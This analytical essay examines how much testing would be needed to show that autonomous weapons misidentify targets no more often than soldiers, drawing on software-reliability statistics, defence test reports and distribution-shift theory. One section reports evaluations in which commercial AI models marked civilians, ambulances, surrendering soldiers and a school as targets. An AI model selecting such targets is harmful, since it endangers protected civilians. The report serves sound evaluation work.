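The rarer the errors, the more data a comparison needs, as research on driverless cars shows. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers did in 2013. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to do this. Showing a 20% improvement with 80% power would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years, and showing a 5% improvement would take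 215 billion miles. Reported crashes were about 170 times as common as deaths, so counting crashes instead reduces the requirement for a 20% improvement to 65 million miles, or three years. Fleets such as Waymo's can keep adding miles in peacetime, but a weapon adds real attacks only in war.

### Why copies of one program fail together

Engagements under similar conditions provide less evidence than the same number under varied conditions, so an army that needs 2,300 engagements can't necessarily get them by flying many drones for a week. Fifty drones with the same software and sensors, looking at the same farm truck from the same side, will probably all classify it the same way, so their results amount to one test. In real operations the drones see different trucks, but those trucks may stand in the same town under the same low sun, so the drones may still make the same errors.

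Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Here *m* is the number of engagements in each cluster, such as one town in one week, and *ρ* measures how alike the outcomes within a cluster are. *ρ* is 0 if outcomes within a cluster are no more alike than outcomes from different clusters, and 1 if they are all the same. With clusters of 50 and a *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The test of 2% against 1% then needs about 13,600 engagements in each group, assuming that the soldiers' errors cluster as much as the weapon's. A clean record of 299 attacks would count as about 51 independent attacks, which raises the upper bound from 1% to nearly 6%.

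The value of 0.1 is only an illustration. Measuring *ρ* requires many separate clusters, so a developer who tests in one place cannot tell how strong the evidence from those tests is. Three hundred engagements in 300 different places are much better evidence than 300 in one.

A designer might try to avoid this problem by fitting two recognition programs, written by different teams, and letting the weapon fire only when they agree. If each is wrong 2% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong together 0.04% of the time. Software engineers had the same idea decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on average 7 times in 10,000, but they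 failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

One reason is that some inputs are hard for any version. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that when one version fails on an input, this suggests the input is difficult, so the other version is more likely to fail on it too. Both recognition programs may misidentify a truck with a length of pipe on its roof, for example. The weapon's joint error rate could then be anywhere up to 2%, and the only way to measure it is to test the pair, which again takes the full number of engagements.

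### What an update does to the count

The 299 attacks are evidence about the software that made them. If engineers change the software after the 200th attack, the remaining 99 are evidence about a different program, and how much the first 200 still count depends on what the engineers changed.

Littlewood and Strigini note that most models of software reliability assume a repair removes the fault and does no other harm. But a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the program. They see no way to become confident in a repair except to run the program for a long time without seeing a failure that the repair caused. Confidence is harder to gain with a neural network, because retraining it on one kind of truck can unintentionally change how it classifies other things.

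Repairs also bring smaller and smaller gains. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose a little less than fourfold. Common faults show up early, and the rarer ones that remain take longer to appear.

Retesting a weapon after each update can also let it pass by chance, even when nobody intends to mislead. Suppose a weapon's true error rate is exactly 1%, so that it has a 5% chance of passing the test of 299 attacks. Each time it fails, the developer makes a change that has no real effect and runs the test again on fresh scenes. After 20 attempts, the chance that it has passed at least once is about 64%. An inspector who sees only the last test would conclude that the final version works, so the developer needs to disclose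 the failed attempts too.

Throwing away all earlier evidence after every change would be too strict. A fix to the radio should have little effect on target recognition, so most of the earlier engagements should still count. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) describes a way to reuse earlier evidence for driverless cars. If an assessor has good reason to believe that the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old, they can combine the old record with a weighted count of new driving, and so need less new evidence. This could apply when a car tested in autumn and winter continues driving into spring.

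In war, it is harder to defend the assumption that a weapon performs no worse than before. Armies often have to update a weapon because the enemy has changed something, such as its camouflage, so the software and the conditions change together. An army could freeze the software to avoid restarting its count of engagements, but the enemy could then study a weapon that doesn't change.

### Software too reliable to test

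Engineers studied the problem of sample size long before anyone applied it to autonomous weapons, and their best-known results are pessimistic. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered flight software that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testing one copy would take an average of more than 1.1 million years to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Fixing bugs during testing does not help enough. They extrapolated from an experimental program whose failure rate fell quickly as its first six bugs were removed, and found that 23 bugs would have to be removed to reach the target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

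Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. If an observer starts out knowing nothing about a program and sees it run for some time without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for as long again without failing. Someone who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure must therefore first watch the program run for a billion hours without failure. By the same reasoning, after 300 attacks without an error, there is about an even chance of at least one error in the next 300.

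These results depend on the failure rate being tested for, so they don't always rule out verifying parity. Butler and Finelli claim infeasibility only for failure rates below one in ten million per hour, and accept that experiments can settle questions about less reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini point out that human surgeons are known to be quite prone to failure, so a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk to patients. Rob Ashmore of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

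Soldiers may well be closer to surgeons than to flight software. If soldiers in some role attack wrongly 5% of the time, 59 independent attacks without an error would show with 95% confidence that the weapon does better. If they are wrong 10% of the time, 29 would be enough. Comparing two measured rates takes more, but the totals are still within reach of a large test programme unless the weapon is only slightly better than the soldiers:

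| Soldiers' rate | Weapon's rate | Engagements in each group, if independent | With a design effect of 5.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 | 2,500 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 900 | 5,300 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 | 13,600 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 | 27,500 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 35,000 | 206,000 |

This is a good reply to the claim that sample size alone makes the performance objection permanent. But it assumes a human error rate of several per cent, and the rate probably varies with the role. Soldiers probably make most of their mistakes in confusing places such as towns, where a fair test is hardest to stage. Against tanks in an open desert, they may be wrong only once in a thousand attacks, and a weapon would then need 2,995 attacks without an error to show that it is better. So the roles that are easiest to test fairly may need the most engagements.

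### Counting what engineers already know

The calculations so far use only the test results, but engineers usually know more. They may have tested the sensors separately, or used much of the same software in an earlier weapon. Bayesian statistics can take this knowledge into account. The assessor starts with a prior, which is a set of probabilities for the possible error rates, and updates it as results come in.

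Prior knowledge has the most influence when the test has produced no errors, because the data then contain so little information. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) treats this as a reason to use prior knowledge. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) warns that an assessor has to specify a complete prior and may fill gaps in their knowledge with assumptions that decide the result.

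Their answer is conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues helped to develop in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the least favourable result.

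For a weapon that has to stay below 1%, the least favourable prior is easy to find. It puts 80% of the probability on a rate of exactly 0.1%, the worst rate that the belief allows, and the other 20% just above 1%, where an unacceptable weapon is most likely to get through the test. After *n* attacks without an error, the probability that the weapon is acceptable is at least:

0.8 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.99ⁿ)

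This passes 95% after 173 attacks, compared with 299 without the prior belief. An assessor who started out 90% confident would need 83 attacks, and one who started out 50% confident would need 326. The 95% also means something different here. It is the probability that the weapon is acceptable given the starting belief, so it is only as reliable as that belief.

A developer might point to its past products to justify 80% confidence in a new weapon. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer with no other information should expect it to succeed next time with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Five successes out of five give 6/7, or about 86%. This calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and that someone has established that the old ones met their performance targets. For autonomous weapons, the second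 assumption is in dispute.

Doubt about whether results are independent also limits what a clean record can show. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, applied conservative Bayesian inference to a classifier whose results might be correlated, using a limit of 1%. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, the guaranteed confidence rises at first as the error-free record grows, then falls and eventually approaches zero. This happens because a very long run without errors starts to suggest that the system has been operating in easy conditions, as a drone does when it patrols the same quiet road for a month. A system with an unacceptable error rate could do equally well there.

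Salako and Muhammad also studied records that count a classifier's failures without separating them by type. An autonomous weapon's record would have this defect if it lumped together hitting a civilian truck and sparing a tank. They found that an assessor who tries to be cautious with such records can still end up dangerously optimistic. They assume that the right answer has been correctly established in each case, which is often doubtful in war. They also limit their results to periods without significant software updates, such as further training or a new decision threshold.

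Winkler and colleagues object to deliberate caution in general and prefer candid estimates, because a pessimistic figure can lead to bad decisions when someone uses it in a later calculation. For example, if an army tests for parity by comparing the upper bound on the weapon's error rate with the average rate for soldiers, it may reject the weapon and send soldiers who make more mistakes. The objection is sound if the candid prior rests on real knowledge, but when the assessor works for the manufacturer, an outsider has good reason to prefer a cautious prior.

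### Testing faster

Some systems can get through their decisions much faster in a test than in use, and Butler and Finelli show how much time this saves. If a program handles ten inputs a second in flight and each takes a tenth of a second to test, showing that it meets the one-in-a-billion target takes over a million years. If it handles one input a day, with the same test time per input, the total falls to about 16 months. They thought this of little use for aircraft, whose computers run continuously.

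A weapon that chooses targets is more like the slow system, because it may attack only once. But its recognition software could judge 35,000 recorded scenes in about an hour, at a tenth of a second each. A hundred soldiers taking ten seconds a scene could judge as many in about the same time, although each soldier's 350 answers also form a cluster. Collecting 35,000 scenes that are really different and finding out what was in each is the slow part. The recordings may also not resemble the next war, however quickly they are judged.

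Importance sampling reduces the number of scenes a test needs. Testers choose many situations in which failure is likely, then weight each result by how often that situation occurs in real use. For example, if hard scenes make up 1% of attacks, and a weapon is wrong in 40% of them but only 0.1% of the others, its overall error rate is about 0.5%, and most of its errors come from the hard scenes. A random sample of 1,000 attacks would contain only about ten hard scenes. If testers make half of the 1,000 scenes hard, they can measure the 40% quite accurately, then give it a weight of 1% when they calculate the overall rate.

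Researchers have used importance sampling to test driverless cars, but as Salako and Muhammad observe, methods of this kind typically need detailed data or a validated model of the world. The weights must reflect how often each kind of scene occurs in use. In the example, if hard scenes make up 5% of attacks instead of 1%, the same weapon's rate rises from 0.5% to about 2.1%. It would pass a test with a limit of 1% and then exceed that limit in use. The soldiers' rate might rise as well, so the comparison needs the right weights for both. On a road, the share of hard scenes depends on things like weather and traffic, which people can measure in advance. In a war, the enemy can make hard scenes more common once it learns which ones they are.

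## Tests before fielding and how far their results carry over

If a weapon makes 299 independent test attacks without an error, its error rate is probably below 1% in attacks like those in the test. Whether it is below 1% in a war depends on how closely the war resembles the test.

Armies usually start with simulation and with tests of single components on stored images. They then try the weapon on a range, and finally give it to ordinary troops for an operational test. The later tests are more realistic but include far fewer engagements, because each engagement needs real vehicles, crews and airspace.

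### What each stage yields

In a simulation, the weapon's software receives artificial sensor data from a computer model of the battlefield. It can make thousands of attacks in a day, and the testers know exactly what is in each scene because they placed every truck and person. They can also repeat a scene with one thing changed, such as the height of the sun, and see whether the decision changes. But the result holds only for the modelled world. A dogfighting program from DARPA, the American military research agency, easily beat a human pilot in a digital simulation, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, but in a simulator programmers decide how the aircraft fly and what their sensors detect.

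Mistakes in a simulator are hard to notice when the same company wrote both the simulator and the weapon's software. If its engineers wrongly believe that a parked tank always looks cold to a heat sensor, both programs will contain the mistake and the weapon will pass. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the Pentagon give developers and testers common, validated simulation tools. Validating a simulator means comparing its output with live trials, so simulation can extend the results of those trials but can't replace them.

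A component test runs the recognition software by itself on images that people have already labelled. If the images show 500 tanks and 500 civilian trucks, and the software misses 25 tanks and mistakes 5 trucks for tanks, its error rates are 5% for tanks and 1% for trucks. Testers can repeat the test at every threshold and after every software update.

The result is only as reliable as the images and their labels. If 2% of the labels are wrong, testers cannot use those images to show that the software is wrong 1% of the time. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, write that training data must represent what the system will meet in use and have correct and complete labels. The same is true of test data. A common fault is to take the test images from the same flights as the training images, so that both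 sets show the same vehicles in the same light through the same sensor.

Even a fair score on single images does not measure the error rate of attacks, because a drone may see a vehicle in hundreds of successive frames, many of them blurred, and its software combines them before the drone attacks. The CNAS researchers warn that technical measures of a module or system "may not correlate directly to operational performance", and want testers and operators to keep revising the measures together.

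In range trials, the real weapon searches for real vehicles with its own sensor. These trials can reveal faults that stored images cannot, such as vibration that blurs the picture or a delay between recognising a vehicle and steering towards it. But a range has the same hills every time and often the same few vehicles. Testers will not release an armed weapon among real civilians, so they have to use dummies, or actors and an inert weapon.

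Safety also limits what testers can try. Haugh and colleagues point out that the software will probably still contain major bugs at this stage, and that no operator is there to supply common sense. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester. Among other methods, it recommends combining live and simulated elements. For example, a real drone over an empty field might receive simulated images of a crowded road. This is safe, but the results again depend on how good the simulation is.

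In an operational test, ordinary troops use the weapon on a realistic mission, often against other troops who play the enemy. Using ordinary troops matters because an autonomous weapon's error rate depends partly on the people who release it. A commander who sends it over a busy road for six hours will get more wrongful engagements than one who sends it over an empty road for ten minutes. An operational test therefore gives the best estimate of the weapon's error rate available before a war. But the test may include only a few dozen engagements, and the civilians in it are actors who know they are in a test.

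### Looking inside the system

A few dozen successful missions can't show why the weapon succeeded. It may have learned to recognise tanks, or to treat any vehicle on the test range's dirt tracks as a tank. Its score on that range would be the same either way, and the difference would appear only when the weapon was used somewhere else.

Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, conclude that testers cannot verify autonomous systems just by watching how they behave on missions. The lead author is David Sparrow, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which advises the Pentagon. He is not the philosopher Robert Sparrow. The paper divides a machine's decision into perceiving what is there, reasoning about it, and selecting an action. If a drone attacks a farm truck, its software may have mistaken the truck for a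 launcher, or recognised the truck but wrongly inferred that it carried ammunition. The two mistakes need different repairs and would recur in different situations. To tell them apart, testers need instruments that record the software's internal states. Much of that equipment did not exist in 2018, and recording the states of a neural network is still much easier than explaining what they mean.

They also argue that there are too many combinations of inputs, memory, missions and possible actions to test "even a representative sample". But they say that ordinary testing works for systems that respond to a few simple measurements, such as anti-lock brakes, so their argument does not apply to every autonomous weapon. By that standard, a gun that fires at anything fast enough and close enough to a ship is much easier to test than a drone that interprets what it sees in a street.

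Where testing is not enough, they recommend combining all the available evidence in an assurance case. They cite explosives as a precedent. The military accepts explosives once analysts put the chance of a catastrophe below one in a million or one in ten million, which is far too low to test directly. Those analysts can rely on well-understood physics and chemistry, but nobody has a comparable theory of neural networks.

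Engineers can replace some testing with mathematical proof. Haugh and colleagues give the example of proving that a weapon cannot fire while its turret is rotating. A designer might also prove that the software never issues a firing command when its computed position is outside the permitted area. But to prove that the weapon never attacks a civilian, someone would first have to define a civilian in terms of sensor readings. Engineers also have to redo a proof when the software changes, which is a problem for a weapon that an army updates every few weeks.

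The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) takes a similar view of the limits, stating that traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible for many AI components". Among the reasons it gives are that small changes in the input can change the output, and that the output depends in complex ways on the training data. It adds that rapid changes to the system make it even harder to generalise from particular tests. The remedies it proposes include involving testers earlier, writing testable requirements and using more mathematical proof. These should produce better weapons and better evidence, but none of them allows testers to sample the conditions of the next war.

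### Cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office

How much anyone learns from operational tests also depends on who oversees them. In the United States, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees them and is independent of the services that buy the weapons. Congress created the office in 1983, after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York had failed tests, according to a letter from Democratic lawmakers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

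In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said a review had found redundant functions that made it harder to deploy the best systems quickly, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Figures in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, add up to 89 authorised civilian posts before the order, 30 just after it and 45 by January 2026. Warren's office puts the starting figure at 126. The cyber staff recovered more than the land warfare staff, going from 10 posts to 5 and then 9, while land warfare went from 19 to 4 and then 5.

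The number of weapons programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route to the field, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Warren's office quotes GAO's concern that the services may be using this route to avoid operational tests. Hegseth's order also ended the testing office's support from IDA, which managed the raw test data, and staff told GAO that they had no access to the data for about two months. GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

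GAO concluded that the cuts increase the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortcomings. This finding covers weapons in general and does not identify an autonomous weapon that passed testing with a fault. But verifying that an autonomous weapon chooses targets as well as humans would take more testing and more specialised staff than most weapons need, and the office has about half the civilian posts it had in GAO's count.

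Outsiders can also see less of what the office finds. By the end of July 2026 it had removed all its annual reports from its public website. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that a defence official said foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities from them. This worry is reasonable for autonomous weapons in particular, since an enemy could use a list of the scenes in which a recogniser fails to decide what to stage. But with the reports removed, everyone without access would have to take a claim of parity based on these tests on trust.

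### What a test score guarantees in new conditions

Suppose that the tests were honest and the sample large. The weapon's error rate can still rise in a war because of distribution shift. A theorem in machine learning sets a limit on how far:

error in use ≤ error in the test + ½*d* + *λ*

Theorists call the error in the test the "source error" and the error in use the "target error", where "target" refers to the new conditions, not to military targets. Each is the share of scenes that the recogniser gets wrong, whether it mistakes a truck for a tank or a tank for a truck. Testers can measure the source error.

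The divergence, *d*, measures how different the two sets of scenes are for this kind of recogniser. Training the same neural network on different data can produce many different recognisers, and any two of them will disagree about some scenes. If a pair disagrees on 1% of the test scenes and 21% of the wartime scenes, the gap is 20 percentage points. The divergence is twice the largest such gap for any pair of recognisers that the network could have become.

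The last term, *λ*, is the best joint error, which is the lowest sum of test and war error rates that any one of those possible recognisers could achieve. It is large when no single recogniser could do well in both. That would happen if white pickup trucks carried farmers in the test images but fighters in the war, and nothing in the images distinguished the two groups.

To prove the formula, let *f* be the best joint recogniser. In the war, the weapon's recogniser can be wrong only where *f* is wrong or where the two disagree, so its error is at most *f*'s wartime error plus their wartime rate of disagreement. That rate is at most ½*d* higher than their rate of disagreement in the test. In the test, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their test errors. Combining these three bounds gives the formula.

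If the test error is 2%, half the divergence (½*d*) is 20 points and *λ* is 3%, the error in the war is at most 25%. It might still be 2%, because the formula gives only an upper limit. But if soldiers are wrong 5% of the time, a limit of 25% can't establish that the weapon is at least as good. To guarantee an error of at most 5% with the same test error, ½*d* and *λ* would have to add up to no more than 3 points.

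The ceiling is often too high to be useful for large neural networks. They are so flexible that the same network could be trained into either of two recognisers that agree on almost every test image but disagree on most images of a slightly different kind. The formula therefore explains why a low test error guarantees little by itself, but it is not evidence that autonomous weapons do badly in war.

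Estimating *d* requires images from both sets of conditions, but not labels. One method is to train a program to tell the two sets apart. If it succeeds easily, the divergence is large. Before a war, however, there are no wartime images to train it on. An army can photograph the likely battlefield in peacetime and learn about its roads, buildings and civilian trucks, but the photographs will not show the smoke, rubble, refugees or vehicles the enemy has yet to modify. Sparrow and colleagues make the same point about sampling in general, and say that the relevant distributions are probably unknown even without an adversary.

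Once the fighting starts, a military can estimate *d* by running the system without letting it fire and collecting the images. The best joint error is harder to estimate because it also requires ground truth. Before the war, a military can estimate both most accurately for operating conditions that change little, such as those on the open sea, where the background is simple and warships are hard to disguise as anything smaller.

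Shift can come from a change as small as a new sensor angle. In 2021 the US Air Force described a target recogniser that failed when it received images from a sensor at a different angle. A vehicle seen from above shows its roof rather than its side, so a recogniser can perform well on one view and poorly on the other. Recognition software has since improved, and developers can now train on more viewpoints. But tests that use a single sensor angle still can't reveal this weakness, however many images they contain.

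### Cases that testers don't think of

Tests before fielding can miss edge cases, even if ordinary scenes are the same in war as in testing. Suppose there are a hundred kinds of odd situation, such as a tank in a playground or a hearse with a military escort, and each arises once in 10,000 attacks, so together they make up 1% of attacks. A random sample of 300 real attacks would contain about three odd situations, which might be enough to reveal that the weapon handles them badly. Before a war, however, testers have to stage the scenes, and they can stage only the ones they think of.

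Sparrow and colleagues discuss two kinds of accident from 2018 or shortly before. Tesla cars in a semi-autonomous mode twice ran into the back of a stationary fire engine at 60 miles an hour. An experimental Uber car with a safety driver behind the wheel killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road at night, away from a crosswalk. When IDA's analysts wrote, investigators had not yet established whether the causes were faulty hardware, faulty software or deliberate design choices. Parked fire engines and people crossing at night are not unusual, and these companies had far more data on driving than any army has on attacks. Road vehicles have changed a great deal since, so the accidents are evidence of how tests can miss things, but not of how well the technology works now.

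Human operators used to handle many edge cases without anyone noticing. Testers of a tank's gun never had to check that it would hold fire when children were climbing on the target, because the gunner made that decision. Sparrow and colleagues point out that when a machine takes over the decision, testers have to check explicitly for failures that training and common sense used to prevent. Nobody has a complete list of these failures because testers never needed one before.

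Automated search can find some of the scenes that a recogniser gets wrong. A program gradually changes a simulated scene, for instance by lowering the light or adding cargo to a truck, until the recogniser's answer changes. The September guidebook from the Department of Defense includes automated searches for outliers and tests at the boundaries of a system's performance. These methods are good at finding failures that engineers can repair, but they don't give an error rate unless someone knows how often such scenes arise in use. They can test only changes that the simulator can represent.

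### Vals AI's tests on drone and satellite images

In November 2026, Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov published tests of general-purpose AI models on military imagery in *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, from Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. They mainly tested whether the models would help select targets, but the models also selected many wrong ones.

In the first test, the models marked targets in simulated drone images. Jaff and Ozerov built a three-dimensional computer scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, villages, armoured vehicles, soldiers, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. They saved images from almost 200 camera views in the scene, imitating the view from three kinds of drone: one that crashes into its target, one that drops bombs and one that only observes.

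The second test was a longer survey of a battlefield. The models reported whether they could see people in each image. If they did, a simulated strike followed, and the models then saw pictures of the results. In one version they also chose where the drone went next. The third test used real satellite photographs of Minab in Iran, where a primary school stands beside a military compound. American missiles hit the school in February 2026.

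The models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 drew boxes around 14 civilians in one scene. The same model marked the Minab school in 69% of its responses, twice the rate of any other company's model, while OpenAI's three models never marked it. The researchers counted a response as marking the school if a box covered the building or a point fell inside its outline, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. In the photographs, which dated from 2024 and 2025, a wall separated the school from the compound.

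Vals AI states that its tests did not evaluate how accurately the models choose targets, whether they would follow the laws of war, or how well they would work within the American military's procedures. No soldiers or analysts looked at the same images, so there is no human error rate to compare with. The scenes also do not appear in the proportions a weapon would encounter. The 69% comes from many responses about one school, so it is much less informative about schools in general than about that school. OpenAI's zero has the same limitation.

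The results also don't show whether a model rarely marked the school because it recognized the building or because it rarely marked anything. NDTV reports that 92% of satellite responses from Opus 5.5 marked at least one target, compared with 13% from xAI's Grok. In some trials the researchers asked for up to three targets, which may have led the models to mark more than they otherwise would have.

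Distribution shift can make bad results misleading too. Most of the drone scenes were generated images, and the models might do better or worse on real footage. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* notes that the models were also commercial ones, not versions that companies might supply to a military. An Anthropic spokesperson told reporters that the evaluation concerned image recognition, not competence in any real operation, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*.

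These limits matter less when the results are used to test the broad claim that a current general-purpose model can be relied on to leave schools and ambulances alone. A handful of failures is enough to refute that claim, although a handful of successes could not have confirmed it.

Vals AI thinks that delays and the limited computing power on a drone make these models awkward for real-time targeting. It sees a more immediate risk that people will use them to label large amounts of combat video for training smaller targeting systems, UA.News reports. A civilian whom the model labelled as a soldier would then enter the training data as a soldier. If developers took their test images from the same labelled video, the component test would mark the smaller system correct for repeating the mistake.

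### Comparing machines with soldiers

Vals AI did not test any people, and most of the literature also lacks a human comparison. Lena Trabucco, a researcher on military technology and law, wrote *Beyond the Ban* with Kevin Jon Heller, who expects machines to overtake soldiers. They complain that writers argue about what machines can do while largely ignoring soldiers' mistakes, and that nobody has systematically compared the two.

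They propose that researchers list, for each rule of humanitarian law, the cognitive tasks a combatant must perform to comply with it. The researchers would then measure how well current machines and soldiers perform those tasks, estimate how far each could improve, and map the situations in which machines would comply better and those in which soldiers would.

Their first example is a civilian truck carrying building supplies in an area where enemy forces operate. To spare it, a combatant must recognise that it is a vehicle rather than a gun emplacement, a truck rather than a tank, civilian rather than military, and loaded with building supplies rather than ammunition. Suppose a machine gets each of these right 98% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets all four right about 92% of the time and wrongly attacks the truck about 8% of the time. If the errors always occur together,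 it wrongly attacks only 2% of the time. Testing each task separately can't show whether the errors occur together, so researchers would also need to test the whole decision.

The second example is a real case from Afghanistan. Women were cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where Americans had been attacked before. American soldiers mistook the sickles for guns and the women for men, because the women had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass. The soldiers killed one woman and injured four. Trabucco and Heller think that a machine might eventually do better because it would not infer danger from earlier attacks. But a recogniser that had learned to identify women by their headscarves could have made the same mistake.

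They similarly claim that a machine would not show what they call friend/foe bias, the tendency of soldiers in combat to take an unknown vehicle for an enemy one because they expect to see the enemy. But a trained recogniser acquires something like expectations from its data. If nine in ten of the trucks in its training images were military, it will tend to classify an ambiguous truck as military. Developers can correct for this if they know the true proportion of military trucks where troops will use the weapon, but war changes that proportion.

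Trabucco and Heller also suggest letting machines that can't always tell lawful targets from unlawful ones attack only categories that are unquestionably lawful. They say this would "essentially guarantee" compliance with the principle of distinction. It would help a good deal, but a weapon allowed to attack only tanks can still mistake a truck for a tank, and testers would still need to measure how often it does.

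Trabucco and Heller propose research but report no tests of their own. If someone did that research and a machine beat a group of soldiers in a realistic trial, the result would predict which would do better in combat only if both the machine and the soldiers performed in combat much as they had in the trial.

Soldiers probably perform better in trials than they would in combat. Trabucco and Heller review research which finds that noise, heat, lack of sleep and time pressure all make people worse at military tasks, and that stress from the threat of harm impairs them most. Under that stress, people notice less of what is around them, hold less in memory and act without checking the consequences. Testers can keep soldiers awake and play recordings of gunfire, but they can't make them believe that they are about to die. They can reproduce the effect found in a separate experiment, that people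 holding a gun are more likely to see guns in other people's hands.

Records from real wars give some idea of how badly soldiers do in combat, but we can't tell from them how much worse that is than in trials. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and fighting vehicles that were lost, or 77%. This is a share of losses, not a rate of error, and it is high partly because Iraqi forces destroyed only eight. To measure how far performance had dropped from training, researchers would need to know how many vehicles the crews looked at and decided not to shoot.

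So both error rates can rise between a trial and a war, for different reasons. Suppose that soldiers are wrong 4% of the time in a trial and a machine 3%. In combat, fear and exhaustion might double the soldiers' rate to 8%. If the combat scenes resemble the machine's test scenes, its rate stays at 3% and its advantage over the soldiers grows. If they don't, its rate might rise to 12%, and it would make more wrongful engagements than the soldiers.

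In one respect, trials are probably a better guide to how people will perform in war than to how machines will. Fear and fatigue affect people now much as they did in 1991, so past wars offer some basis for correcting soldiers' trial results, but there is no such basis for a new recogniser. However, when engineers know what has changed, they can test the machine in the new conditions thousands of times and measure the effect, which they can't do with frightened soldiers. An army could therefore learn a lot by putting both through the same trial in the dark, in dust, with unfamiliar vehicles and after a night without sleep, and recording how quickly each gets worse.

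## Decoys, camouflage and spoofing

Deception is a distribution shift that an opponent chooses because the weapon fails under it. If netting over a tank confuses a drone's camera, an opponent who finds out will put netting over more tanks. Fog also makes it harder for a drone to recognise vehicles, but how thick it gets doesn't depend on how well the camera works in it.

Weather produces a mix of easy and hard scenes, but an opponent who finds a kind of scene that a recogniser gets wrong 40% of the time can produce it repeatedly. The overall error rate then moves towards 40%. The bound on error under distribution shift covers both weather and opponents, but only an opponent has a reason to push the error up to it. Disguises take time and money and get in the crew's way, though, and soldiers under fire may not bother with them, so the true rate probably falls between the average and the worst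 case.

Camouflage hides a real target, and a decoy imitates one. Jamming drowns out a signal the weapon relies on, while spoofing replaces it with a false one, such as a satellite navigation signal that gives the wrong position.

### How a test result goes out of date

The opponent first works out what the sensor responds to. Soldiers can watch which vehicles the drones attack and which they pass over, or take apart a crashed drone. Someone who can send a model many inputs and study its outputs may also learn about its training data and weaknesses, even with limited access, according to *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a National Academies report on testing AI for the US Air Force.

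The opponent then alters how its vehicles look or what signals they emit. The weapon's error rate changes, although its software is the same as when it passed its tests. Eventually the army notices, collects examples of the new disguise and retrains the system. The retrained system has hardly any track record, because evidence about the old version only partly applies to it. The opponent starts studying the new version too.

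An army may not have time to build a new record of the weapon's accuracy before the opponent changes its methods again. Telling a 1% error rate from a 2% one takes about 2,300 independent attacks. If the opponent changes its methods every three months, the army would have to carry out about 25 attacks a day and establish what each one hit. Even showing that the rate is below 1%, which takes 299 attacks without an error, would require more than three a day. Tests on stored images can't replace these attacks, because the images don't contain disguises that the opponent has yet to invent.

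The army may also be slow to notice that anything has changed. A drone that flies past a hidden tank leaves no wreckage to reveal the error, and one that destroys a dummy tank may send back video that looks like a success. Deception can therefore worsen a drone's targeting and, unless someone checks the wreckage, also make the record of its performance inaccurate.

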